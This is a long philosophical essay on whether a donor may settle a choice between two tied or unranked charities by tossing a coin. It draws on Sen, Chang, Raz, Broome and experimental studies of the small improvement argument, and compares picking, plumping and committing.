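# Choosing between tied or unranked ways of doing good: can a coin toss settle it?

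## What is left to decide when altruistic reasons run out?

Altruistic reasons favour an option because of the good it does for other people. They often settle a choice. If one charity can cure twice as many patients of the same disease with the same money, a donor who cares about the patients has a reason to prefer it. But sometimes two options are tied on these reasons, or the reasons give no ranking at all. The practical question is whether a person may then choose arbitrarily, for instance by tossing a coin.

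Suppose a donor can make one gift, either to charity A, which pays for operations that restore sight, or to charity B, which treats severe depression. The donor has set the money aside and will not miss it. Neither charity can use half of it, and if the donor chooses neither by the end of the year, the money will help nobody. The donor compares the two as well as they can and reports that they have no decisive reason to choose either.

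### Required, permissible and forbidden

How strictly altruistic reasons bind is a separate question from which option they favour. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, the philosopher Theron Pummer (2025) distinguishes two roles a reason can play. A requiring reason makes an act morally required if nothing opposes it. A permitting reason can only help make an act permissible, by preventing stronger requiring reasons on the other side from making it wrong. Pummer imagines a boulder about to crush a stranger. If you can stop it by pressing a button, without losing anything, you are morally required to press it. If you can save the stranger only by sacrificing your arms, the requiring reason is just as strong, but the loss of your arms is a permitting reason strong enough to let you refuse. Saving the stranger is then optional.

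The donor cannot appeal to a sacrifice like the lost arms, because A and B cost them the same. If A did more good, the balance of requiring reasons would favour A, and a whim in favour of B would not change that. Pummer denies that someone may leave the stranger under the boulder merely because they prefer not to press the button. Pummer does defend some permissions that rest on autonomy rather than sacrifice. For example, a person may become a musician even where a career in medicine would be better both for others and for that person. But those permissions concern the course of one's own life, which a single bank transfer hardly affects. So if the donor may fund either charity, the explanation must be that the requiring reasons themselves do not favour one gift over the other.

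Other reasons may still settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), philosophers often treat incomparability as a relation between two options and the consideration used to compare them. Two careers may be incomparable in the sense of purpose they would give, while one clearly offers more financial security. Similarly, A and B may be unranked by the good they do for others, but a promise the donor made to B may decide between them. In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni relies on this point in defending the much broader claim that impartial concern for everyone gives no justification for preferring any action to any other. Even if that is right, DiGiovanni writes, norms against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide action.

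Having to choose explains why the donor will end up funding one charity, but it gives no altruistic reason to fund A in particular. This is a problem for the critics DiGiovanni describes, who hold that no two actions are ever incomparable because people always have to choose.

### Four situations behind the same report

"My reasons do not decide" can describe four situations, and a coin toss looks the same from outside in all of them.

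The donor may know that the options are tied, meaning exactly equal in value. Ties are easy to find between nearly identical options, such as two clinics that perform the same operation on the same number of patients at the same price. An exact tie is very unlikely between charities that help different people in different ways. Even if there were one, a small improvement in either charity, such as one extra operation, would make that charity the better choice.

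Alternatively, there may be no ranking for the donor to find. Options are unranked when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The usual sign of this is that a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) gives the example of Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism in West Asia who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill no one, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen argues that Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still be unable to judge either outcome at least as good as the other. He can rank other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Sen calls this incompleteness "assertive" because Ashraf has concluded that he cannot rank the two outcomes, not merely failed to rank them so far.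 Some readers will think a thousand lives outweigh any city, but the idea of unranked options does not depend on this example.

Very different goods can sometimes be ranked without a common unit, so the difference between sight and relief from depression does not show that the donor's charities are unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square's diagonal, which is longer than its side, although the ancient Greeks had no common unit that would measure both. Sen's example is someone who loves bananas and hates apples, and who will choose the banana without needing such a unit. To conclude that the charities are unranked, the donor needs to have tried to compare them and failed.

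In a case of ignorance, by contrast, one charity does more good than the other, but the donor cannot tell which. The donor may lack information, or lack the time to think through a complicated problem. Sen calls the resulting gap in the ranking "tentative" because it could close later, and he regards the advice to find out more as an evasion when the decision is due now. That seems right for a donor facing a year-end deadline on the last day of December, but the same advice would be good in June.

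The last possibility is that the donor has stopped thinking and tosses a coin over a question they could easily have answered. An hour's reading would have shown that B's results are far better, but the donor did not want to spend the hour. Sen says that accepting incomplete rankings does not excuse what he calls "valuational laziness".

In practice these situations are harder to tell apart than their descriptions suggest, and ignorance can even leave options unranked. Suppose the donor wants to count every effect of the gift, including effects on people who will live centuries from now. The total consequences of A and B may well differ in value, but the donor has to choose by what they can expect, and DiGiovanni argues that anyone's grasp of total consequences is so coarse that any precise expected value would be arbitrary. On this account, more reflection would not reveal a true expected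 value. One gift may in fact have the better outcome even though, given the donor's evidence, the two are unranked as prospects. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, and they disagree about whether donors are really in it.

### Optimal and maximal options

Much of the unease about choosing without a deciding reason comes from the assumption that a rational person must keep looking until they find the best option. Sen attacks that assumption in his lecture, using a distinction from the mathematics of ordered sets. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is better.

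Every optimal option is maximal, because nothing can be better than an option that is at least as good as everything else. But a maximal option need not be optimal when some options are unranked. The table shows the donor's case, with doing nothing as a third option that is worse than either gift.

| How A and B compare | Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Optimal options | Maximal options |
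|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes | No | A | A |
| Tied | Yes | Yes | A and B | A and B |
| Unranked | No | No | None | A and B |

In the bottom row, neither gift is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, because no option is better than either of them. A donor who insists on an optimal option will never find one. Accepting a maximal option lets the donor give either gift, but still rules out doing nothing, which is not maximal.

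A maximal option is also much easier to guarantee. As long as "better than" has no cycles, someone who starts with any option on a finite list and keeps switching to a better one will eventually reach an option that nothing beats.

Sen anticipates the objection that leaving a pair unranked shows a failure of evaluation. He replies that every question about the pair has a definite answer. A is not at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A. Anyone who insists that one must be at least as good as the other needs an argument, and saying that a complete ranking would make decisions easier is not enough. This defence works for options that are definitely unranked. It is less help to philosophers who think that hard comparisons are vague. On their view, "A is better than B" is neither true nor false, so not every question about the pair has a definite answer.

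Sen also concedes that, although reasoning can narrow the donor's options to the maximal set, the choice within that set "cannot be guided by reasoning alone". He sees nothing to regret in that latitude. A donor might toss a coin to make this remaining choice.

### Buridan's ass

The traditional illustration is a hungry donkey that stands midway between two equally tempting piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer one. The donkey is named after John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, but it appears nowhere in his writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*. The idea is far older. Aristotle mentions a man as hungry as he is thirsty, stuck between food and drink, and the Persian philosopher al-Ghazali describes a man who wants two equally good dates but can take only one. Al-Ghazali thought the man would surely take one.

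Buridan's name probably became attached to the donkey story because critics wanted to mock his account of free choice. He held that when it is uncertain how good an option is, the will can put off choosing to allow further thought. The parody is a little unfair because, on the encyclopedia's reading, Buridan allowed the will to defer only when the intellect judges it good to consider the matter further, and a nearly starving donkey could hardly judge that.

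Sen uses the story to show that delay can be worse than either choice. Whether or not the donkey can rank the two piles, each is better than starving, so starving is the only option it has clear reason to reject. Likewise, for the donor at the end of the year, leaving the money where it helps nobody is worse than making either gift. Waiting can be reasonable for a donor with months to spare, who may learn something useful. But waiting also has consequences, so the donor has to compare it with the gifts rather than treat it as neutral.

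Sen's version of the story blurs the difference between not knowing a ranking and there being none. He supposes that one pile was very likely larger or more luscious, but that the donkey could not work out which. Ashraf's options had no ranking to discover. Sen covers both cases by broadening "maximal" to mean an option with no *identifiably* better alternative. This does no harm if the aim is to get the donkey fed. It matters for the donor, because a gift with no identifiably better alternative may still be the worse gift, and a donor who learns this in January has grounds for regret that a donor with truly tied options would lack.

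The donkey's story is also a limited guide because one of the donkey's options is clearly bad, and a donor may have no such option. If DiGiovanni is right that impartial altruistic reasons do not rank any pair of actions, then every action is maximal by those reasons, including letting the money lapse. Telling the donor to choose a maximal option would rule out nothing, and the donor would need some other value to explain why they should give at all.

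### What a coin might do

Suppose the donor has thought enough, A and B are both maximal, and no promise or other consideration favors one over the other. The donor could toss a coin for any of three purposes.

The plainest reason to toss a coin is to end deliberation. The donkey needed some way to choose between two acceptable piles of hay, and a coin provides one. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) reports an objection from the philosopher Eugene Chislenko that the coin only moves the problem, because the donor must first decide which coin to use and which charity gets heads. If another toss has to settle those questions, the regress never ends, and if the donor can settle them without a toss, they could have settled the original question the same way. The objection shows that a coin cannot be the only way out of a tie, but not that it is useless. A fair coin gives each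 charity an even chance however the donor assigns the sides, so the donor can assign them arbitrarily without favouring either charity, whereas arbitrarily naming a charity would decide the outcome.

Someone might instead toss the coin for the sake of the people waiting for help, so that those whom A would treat and those whom B would treat get an equal chance. This requires a fair coin, whereas a bent coin that nearly always lands heads would end deliberation just as well as a fair one.

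The most ambitious idea is that tossing creates a new option with a value of its own. "Fund A if heads, B if tails" is a mixed option, a plan that differs from funding A and from funding B. If the two gifts are tied and only expected value counts, the plan is worth exactly as much as either gift, so any advantage must come from something else. For Shao, the advantage is that the chooser may feel less regret after a bad result if a coin produced it. A more surprising proposal, from the debate over DiGiovanni's argument, concerns the structure of the options. Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize among 76 essays in a competition for critiques of that argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Participants in the discussion of that essay consider whether a mixture of A and B can be preferable to some third option C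 when neither A nor B is preferable to C by itself. One participant finds this hard to accept, because once the coin landed, the agent would hold plain A or plain B and would no longer prefer it to C.

A toss can serve one of these purposes without serving another. It might end the donor's deliberation without being owed to anyone, or be fair to the patients without making the outcome any better. The question is which of the three purposes a coin can achieve in each of the donor's four situations.

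## How do unranked options differ from equally good ones?

A small improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better one, but can leave unranked options unranked. The donor can therefore test the two charities by imagining that one does slightly more good for the same money.

Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose there are two reasonable ways of weighing the good the charities do. The first gives most weight to what people are able to do, which favours charity A's sight-restoring operations. The second gives most weight to suffering, which favours charity B's treatment of depression. A scores 10 and 5 on the two weighings, and B scores 6 and 9. In this example, one option counts as better than another only if it scores higher on both weighings, and two options count as equally good only if their scores match on both. A and B are then unranked, because each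 wins on one weighing. If charity A finds a way to perform a few more operations, the gift to A becomes A+, which scores 11 and 6.

| Option | First weighing | Second weighing | Better than A? | Better than B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | – | No |
| B | 6 | 9 | No | – |
| A+ | 11 | 6 | Yes | No |

A+ scores higher than A on both weighings but still scores lower than B on the second, by 6 to 9. If B were instead another eye clinic with the same scores as A, 10 and 5, A and B would be tied, and the same improvement would make A+ better than both.

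The improvement has to be small for the test to work. If charity A became so efficient that it scored 14 and 10, it would beat B on both weighings. But that wouldn't tell a donor whether the original pair was tied or unranked, because such a large improvement would settle the choice in either case.

### The small improvement argument

Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that unranked options exist. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the argument from three premises:

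1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose A and B are equally good. Chang relies on a principle she calls the Substitutability of Equality, which allows equally good options to replace each other in any comparison of the same kind. Replacing A with B in the second premise gives "A+ is better than B", which contradicts the third. So A and B are not equally good. Neither is better, by the first premise, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

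Chang requires all the comparisons to concern the same consideration, because some versions of the argument improve an option by adding something irrelevant, such as a dollar. If charity A started sending its donors a tote bag, the donor might like gift A more, but the gift would do no more good for anyone else. The second premise would then be false as far as altruistic reasons are concerned.

In 1954, the decision theorist Leonard Savage used small improvements to tell preference from indifference. Someone who is truly indifferent between two options should take whichever one comes with a small bonus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the small-improvement argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In a 1974 passage quoted in Thomas Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Ronald de Sousa describes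 a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000 but does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue. De Sousa draws the stronger conclusion that the alternatives are incomparable for her.

Joseph Raz turned the pattern into a general test in 1986. As Andersson and Herlitz (2022) recount in *Value Incommensurability*, Raz holds that two options are incomparable if neither is better and one could improve without becoming better than the other. His example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

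### Being unranked is not a loose kind of equality

Unranked options can't be treated as if they were equally good, because equality is transitive and being unranked is not. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But A can be unranked with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. Someone who swaps A+ for B and then B for A ends up with a worse option than they started with, although neither swap was for a worse option. Swaps between equally good options can never have that result.

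A donor who knows that charities A and B are tied can also work out how B compares with every other charity from how A compares with them. If the donor knows only that A and B are unranked, they have to compare B with each of the others separately.

The argument needs only one part of the transitivity that standard decision theory assumes. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove that the argument is valid exactly when, among the three options, A+ is better than B if A+ is better than A and A and B are equally good. They also show that the argument works with a small worsening instead, under a matching rule. Suppose A− scores 9 and 4. If A and B were tied, B would have to be better than A−, but it is not, because on the first weighing B scores 6 and A− scores 9. So a donor can also run the test by imagining that one charity does slightly less good.

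### Objections to the argument

Standard decision theory requires rankings to be both transitive and complete, where a complete ranking puts every pair of options in one of the three usual relations. The three premises are inconsistent with having both. The usual argument keeps transitivity and gives up completeness, but Raleigh points out that someone could instead keep completeness, conclude that A and B are equally good, and give up transitivity. Such a ranking would make A equal to B, B equal to A+, and A+ better than A. Van Hees and colleagues confirm that it need not be circular. Raleigh concludes that the argument cannot count against completeness until someone gives a separate reason for valuing transitivity more.

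The donor's case provides such a reason. If A can be as good as B while A+ is better than A but not better than B, then equally good options can no longer replace each other in comparisons. "Equally good" would mean little more than "neither is better", and ties would lose the feature that distinguished them from unranked options. That is a serious drawback of keeping completeness, although Raleigh is right that the three premises alone do not establish this.

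Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza object that the reasons for accepting the argument's premises conflict, so someone might find each premise plausible separately and still have no good reason to accept them together. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the two main premises can avoid the conflict. The objection is a useful warning against judging the premises one at a time, but it does not show that the pattern is impossible, because the scores satisfy all three premises and the transitivity rule at once.

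A more direct reply is to reject the third premise by averaging the scores. A and B both average 7.5, which makes them a tie, and A+ averages 8.5, which makes it better than B. But this assumes that the two weighings deserve exactly equal weight. With a 51 to 49 split in favour of the first weighing, A would be better than B. Unless there is a reason to use equal weights, the tie comes from the choice of formula. The vagueness and ignorance explanations both start from the problem of choosing the weights.

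### Incomparability

Raz argues that no relation of value holds between unranked options. Part of his case comes from what people refuse to compare. He holds that someone who would even consider trading time with a spouse for money does not fully have that relationship, because refusing to trade is part of the relationship. This explains some unranked pairs well but does not fit the donor, who is willing to compare the charities and has tried.

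In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang objects to treating two options as incomparable just because none of the three usual relations ("better", "worse" and "equally good") holds between them. Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". This person would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable because neither tastes better, overlooking that they are equally good. Philosophers who recognise only three relations may be making the same kind of mistake, depending on whether anyone can describe a fourth.

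### Parity

Chang starts from the difference in value between two options. This difference can have a direction, if it favours one of them, and a size. She does not think that size always requires a unit of measurement. Two options are on a par when their difference has size but no direction.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes |
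| B is better | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

If two options are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. Chang illustrates parity with lemon sorbet and apple pie, which are delicious in such different ways that the difference in tastiness between them is not zero, as it is between the sorbet and itself, but favours neither. She suggests that options are on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet falls outside that neighbourhood and is worse than a generous slice of pie.

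Chang's main argument that such pairs are comparable starts with a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so they are comparable. She holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

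The scores illustrate how a critic could deny Chang's principle about small changes. If A's first score falls gradually from 10 to 5 while its second score stays at 5, A is still unranked with B when the first score is 7, but worse than B when it reaches 5. Some small change in between must therefore alter the relation. Chang can say that the options were comparable throughout and went from being on a par to being ranked. A follower of Raz can say that they became comparable only at that change. Chang's principle rules out the second answer but doesn't explain why it is wrong, and reasoning by many small steps is notoriously unreliable, since it can also seem to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap.

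Parity can still be useful without this argument. Andersson and Herlitz report that Wlodek Rabinowicz defines it through preferences, so that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. In the donor's case, each of the two reasonable weighings would support one of these preferences.

### Why a range of values is not enough

Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that no reasonable rule for comparing ranges of values can capture parity, though giving each charity one range may seem simpler than giving it two separate scores. With ranges, A would run from 5 to 10, B from 6 to 9, and A+ from 6 to 11.

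Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. On that rule, A+ is not better than A, because their ranges overlap. Chang gives a more general objection. To be better than A, an improved version would need a range entirely above A's. Since A's range reaches higher than B's, the improved version would also be better than B, so no improvement to A could leave it unranked against B. The rule also fails to make an option equal to itself, since identical ranges overlap.

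Chang shows that, under some plausible assumptions, only one rule allows parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if neither end of its range is lower and the ranges are not identical. Two options are on a par if one's range extends both higher and lower than the other's. A and B then come out on a par, as they should, but A+ comes out better than B, because its range has a higher top and both ranges start at 6. The ranges don't include which weighing produced which score.

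Her decisive example supposes that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of any two might be better than either of them alone without being better than the third. This is impossible if a range represents each juice. For a mixture of apple and orange to be better than both of its ingredients but not better than pineapple, pineapple's range must have either the highest top or the highest bottom of the three. The same goes for apple and for orange. But only one juice can have the highest top and only one can have the highest bottom, so at least one of the three must have neither.

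Two scores would fail for the same reason, but three are enough. For example, apple could score 3, 1 and 1, orange 1, 3 and 1, pineapple 1, 1 and 3, and a mixture of apple and orange 4, 4 and 2. The mixture scores higher than apple and orange on all three but lower than pineapple on the last. Chang's argument therefore rules out single ranges but not models with several scores. We can't tell from these models whether the unranked options are on a par or incomparable, because both explanations fit the same scores.

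### Vagueness

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks that the pattern comes from the vagueness of "better". Suppose the right way to combine the two weighings lies somewhere between them, but nothing fixes exactly where. Give the first weighing a share *w* and the second a share 1 − *w*, and assume that both scores use the same unit. The values are then:

- A: 5 + 5*w*
- B: 9 − 3*w*
- A+: 6 + 5*w*

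A is better than B when *w* is above 1/2, and A+ is better than B when *w* is above 3/8. If every share from 0 to 1 is acceptable, "A+ is better than B" is true on some acceptable shares and false on others, so overall it is neither true nor false. On every share, though, one of the three usual relations holds. The small improvement argument fails on this account because its third premise is not true. The donor was right not to call A+ better than B, but would be wrong to say that it is not better.

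Broome also argues that because "better" is vague, no options are definitely unranked. He compares the musical career in Raz's example with a range of legal careers, from terrible to superb. Given the vagueness, some legal careers should be borderline, meaning it is neither true nor false that they are better than the musical one. Now suppose that the careers just below these are definitely unranked with the musical career. Then it is false that the musical career is better than the borderline careers, and not false that they are better than it. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that the borderline careers are therefore better. That contradicts the assumption that they were borderline, so there can be no definitely unranked careers next to them.

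The claim that vagueness explains every case depends on the collapsing principle, which Broome defends by comparing it to a pair of scales that tips at "the slightest asymmetry". Chang replies that the comparison works only for values that can be measured in units, as weight can, and that many values can't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports numerous counterexamples to the principle, so it gives the claim only weak support. The more modest claim that vagueness explains some cases still holds, because "doing more good" is surely vague to some extent, and the donor's pair may be one of the vague cases.

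### Ignorance

The last explanation is that one of the usual relations does hold, but the donor does not know which. Suppose the correct value of *w* is 0.4. A is then worth 7, B 7.8 and A+ 8. B is better than A, and the improvement is enough to make A+ better than B. A donor who did not know *w* would notice neither fact and would report what the small improvement argument predicts. Similarly, someone who adds a dollar to one of two sealed envelopes still does not know which contains more money. Donald Regan holds that people in supposedly hard cases should say only that they are uncertain.

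Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone who has just tasted the sorbet and the pie is the authority on which tastes better to them at that moment. They may judge that neither does, and that adding cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it taste better than the sorbet. More information would not help. For choices where people lack that authority, Chang argues that practical certainty is enough. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off without going back to check, and people can sometimes be equally sure that neither of two options is better and that they are not tied.

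The reply is convincing for desserts but weaker for charities, because the donor has no special authority over what happens to strangers and because practical certainty requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, argues that people facing apparently unranked options usually cannot tell whether a ranking is missing or merely unknown to them. The donor's test can therefore show that the donor does not regard the charities as tied, but not why.

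### Do people judge as the argument predicts?

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested the premises on people recruited online. In the first study, 99 participants compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 compared legal careers at two similar firms. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The researchers then added two extra holidays to the first option and asked again.

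Among participants who had called the two law firms neither better nor worse, 85% now preferred the firm with the extra holidays, as they should if the firms were tied. Of the 42 who had said the same about law and art, 33 did not change their answer. A second study found a similar but weaker contrast when it asked participants to compare going out with friends to doing sports, and one fitness club to another, with a dollar as the improvement. The dollar led 77% of those undecided between the clubs to form a preference, while 60% of those undecided between friends and sports stayed undecided.

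The argument also requires people to agree that the improved option is better than the original. Of the 33 who stayed undecided between law and art, 20 said that a legal career with the extra holidays was better than one without. So about a fifth of the 99 participants made all three judgments. Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity, but the condition they violate applies only to complete rankings. The scores for A, B and A+ also violate it without being inconsistent.

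The results are hard to interpret because people who thought the options were tied, people who thought they were unranked and people who could not tell all had to give the same answer, "neither better nor worse". Messerli and Reuter doubt that ignorance explains the pattern, because most people know what an evening with friends or a workout is like. They add that if the options had been too close to call, the improvement should have made it clear which was better. But someone who is very unsure of their own preferences could easily stay undecided after being offered another dollar.

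In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tried to distinguish incomparability from parity. Participants who were undecided between law and architecture said how many extra holidays would win them over to one of the careers, and how much holidays mattered to them. The average answer was about nine extra holidays. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would choose based on the holidays alone, so those who cared more about holidays would ask for fewer. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.07) and took this as evidence against incomparability. That inference is doubtful, because people who care more about holidays should also need fewer of them if the careers are on a par. The missing relationship is therefore a problem for both views. The roughly 70 participants may just have given unreliable answers to a hypothetical question.

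In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study between which they could not decide, and then offered a 5% discount on one. Among those still undecided, 17 of 29 said the discounted course was better than the same course at full price, compared with 6 of 21 for drinks and 3 of 14 for events. They concluded that most people fit the predicted pattern only when the choice is important.

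Their own control study suggests a simpler explanation. They asked 103 other people only the last question, whether an option with a discount is better than the same option without one. Between 85% and 91% said yes for courses, drinks and events. The original participants had already answered "neither" to similar questions and may have kept doing so out of habit. A donor who tries the test can therefore compare A+ with A first, to check that the imagined improvement counts as one, before considering B.

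## Is it permissible to choose without a deciding reason?

If the donor knows that the two charities are tied, both Raz and Chang would let the donor toss a coin. They disagree about unranked charities, in particular about whether choosing one is an exercise of reason.

### Picking and choosing

Philosophers usually discuss the question in terms that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced in "Picking and Choosing", a paper in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977). In their sense, a person chooses an option when they take it because they prefer it to the others, and picks when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, but you don't prefer any sweet to the rest. Leibniz wrote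 that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", and Ullmann-Margalit agrees, if choosing requires a reason. But people can still pick a sweet without a reason to prefer it.

Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that a choice can have a cause that is not a reason. All behaviour has causes, and these are usually also the person's reasons. When the reasons fail to single out an option, a causal process unrelated to those reasons settles the choice. A sceptic might reply that there is always a hidden reason, such as that this sweet was the nearest. But nearness may explain why your hand went to the sweet even though you never counted it in the sweet's favour. Picking therefore does not require an uncaused act of will.

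Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser think that picking is common. Their standard example is a supermarket shopper who takes one of many identical packets without a thought. A choice counts as picking when the reasons favor no option, however high the stakes. Someone who faces two closed doors and knows that something wonderful is behind one, but has no clue which, can only pick. They also consider it rational to pick a hotel without comparing the alternatives in detail, to save time and effort.

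In the hotel case, unlike the sweets case, one option may well be better, and the traveller has decided not to look. That is sensible when a poor guess means only one dull evening for the traveller. When a donor reasons the same way, other people bear the consequences of a poor guess.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also complain that decision theorists bring in indifference only to fill the gaps that preference leaves in a ranking, and then forget about it. This practice treats every pair without a preference as a tie, which the small improvement argument shows is a mistake. Their own account fits options with equally balanced reasons, but leaves open whether someone may pick in the same way between unranked options.

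### What a coin adds to picking

Stone distinguishes picking from three similar ways of deciding. The donor could use any of the four.

| Way of deciding | What settles it | How the donor might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | A cause unrelated to reasons | Pays whichever charity's page happens to be open |
| Brute desire | A bare want | Wants to fund B, without thinking B better |
| Hunch | A feeling that one option is better | Suspects that B does more good, but cannot say why |
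| Formal lottery | A chance device | Funds A if the coin lands heads |

A hunch differs from the other methods because it is about the merits of the options. If the donor's hunches tend to be right, a hunch is weak evidence, so the donor who follows it has a reason. If they are no better than guesses, the donor who follows one is still picking, but with too much confidence.

In objecting to coins, Chislenko points out that the donor must assign heads to one of the charities before tossing. That assignment is itself a pick, which gives a further argument that picking is possible, since someone unable to pick could not use a coin to break a tie.

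Tossing a fair coin to choose between charities keeps out influences the donor might not notice. Someone who tries to pick between A and B without a reason may be following a brute desire, or a mild prejudice against one group of patients, while believing that nothing swayed them. With a coin, the same prejudice can at most affect which charity gets heads. But the donor has to assign the sides before tossing and then abide by the result, because a donor who tosses again whenever the coin favours one charity is still following a preference.

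The donor can also have good reasons to use the coin, such as saving time, without having any reason to favour the charity it selects. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. If someone asks "Why A?", the donor can truthfully answer that A and B were both acceptable and the coin selected A. This justifies funding A but does not show that A was preferable to B, which is impossible to show when the two are tied.

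### The permissive view

Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, states the permissive view as the principle that any maximal option is permissible, where an option is maximal if no available option is strictly preferred to it. Bradley describes the principle as fairly commonly accepted, but challenges it because of the trouble it causes in a series of choices. For a single choice it is attractive, because anyone who criticises the donor for funding A should be able to name a gift that the donor ought to have made instead. They cannot name B, because B is not better.

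Raz also permits choosing without a deciding reason, because he gives reason a more limited role. Boot (2008) explains in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that Raz thinks reason determines which options are "rationally eligible", and the will then selects among them. Raz distinguishes this from indifference, because the choice does not matter when options are equally good but may matter a great deal when they are incomparable, even though reason cannot settle it.

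Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, contrasts two conceptions of human action that Raz describes. According to "rationalism", people normally do what they believe the strongest reasons support. According to the "classical conception", which Raz prefers, they normally do something they believe to be eligible, because they choose to. Raz argues that only desires could plausibly rank most of the options that values leave unranked, and that desires are not reasons. If he is right, people have several eligible options most of the time, and the donor's situation is ordinary.

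Chang objects that Raz cannot explain how the will makes such a choice rational. Raz's example is a choice between a pear and a banana that are incomparable as desserts. He says that wanting the pear is not a reason that bears on the comparison, but that it can make choosing the pear rational. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that if the want was relevant all along, Raz counts it twice, once in concluding that the fruits are incomparable and again in selecting the pear. If it becomes relevant only later, the person has switched to a different choice, in which the pear is better.

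The dilemma is a good argument against the view that wanting the pear shows why the pear, rather than the banana, was the rational choice. It does not undermine the weaker view that both fruits were eligible. The donor needs only the weaker view, because someone who tosses a coin does not claim that the result gives them a reason to think A preferable.

### Plumping, committing and drifting

Chang rejects even the weaker claim for options that are truly incomparable. She thinks each way two options can compare has its own fitting response. The first four rows below follow her list, and the last adds her answer for options on a par.

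| How A and B compare | Fitting response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Choose A | Rational |
| A is worse | Choose B | Rational |
| Equally good | Pick either, for example with a coin | Rational |
| Incomparable | Plump for either | Arational |
| On a par | Commit to one, or drift into one | Rational |

Plumping looks just like picking from outside, since both are arbitrary selections that no reason guides. According to Chang, someone who picks has concluded that the options are equally good, whereas someone who plumps has no conclusion about how they compare to act on. Her example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who has already lost one son to the war. If Sartre is right that no reasons or values exist before the young man chooses, the young man does not choose as a rational agent. His choice would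 be "arational", meaning that reason has nothing to do with it, which is a milder verdict than "irrational".

The obvious reply is that the donor does have a conclusion, which is that neither charity is worse. Chang answers that "not worse" can report the result of a comparison or merely the absence of one. In an example she uses for a different purpose, the number four is not worse than fried eggs in tastiness, because numbers have no taste. That would be a poor reason to choose the number four.

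The donor's charities are different. Both gifts do a great deal of good for people, both are better than letting the money lapse, and the donor can compare them on each weighing separately. The donor examined them and found that neither is worse. Even if no overall comparison holds between A and B, the donor has already learned a lot about them by reasoning.

Chang thinks that hard choices are usually between options on a par, and that we can settle these by creating new reasons, a more ambitious proposal than tossing a coin. She distinguishes "given" reasons, whose source lies outside the agent, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing to some feature of an option. Suppose careers in law and philosophy are on a par for you. If you commit to the financial security of a legal career, that security becomes a new reason to be a lawyer. You may now have most reason to take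 up law, although you did not before. Chang distinguishes commitments from promises, which depend on someone else's acceptance and trigger a reason that was already there. You can make a commitment alone and withdraw it a moment later.

A person can create new reasons only where the given reasons have left options on a par, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. Even when options are on a par, people don't have to create a reason. They may instead drift, which means taking an option intentionally without standing behind any feature of it. Someone might drift into law, for example, because it was the easiest path. Chang counts drifting as rational too.

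It seems to follow that a donor whose charities are on a par may toss a coin. Chang reserves coins for ties. She says it would be rational to flip a coin between two careers if they were equally good, but she denies that they are. However, a donor who follows a coin takes an option intentionally but without standing behind any of its features, which fits her description of drifting. The donor gives up the chance to become a person with a special reason to restore people's sight.

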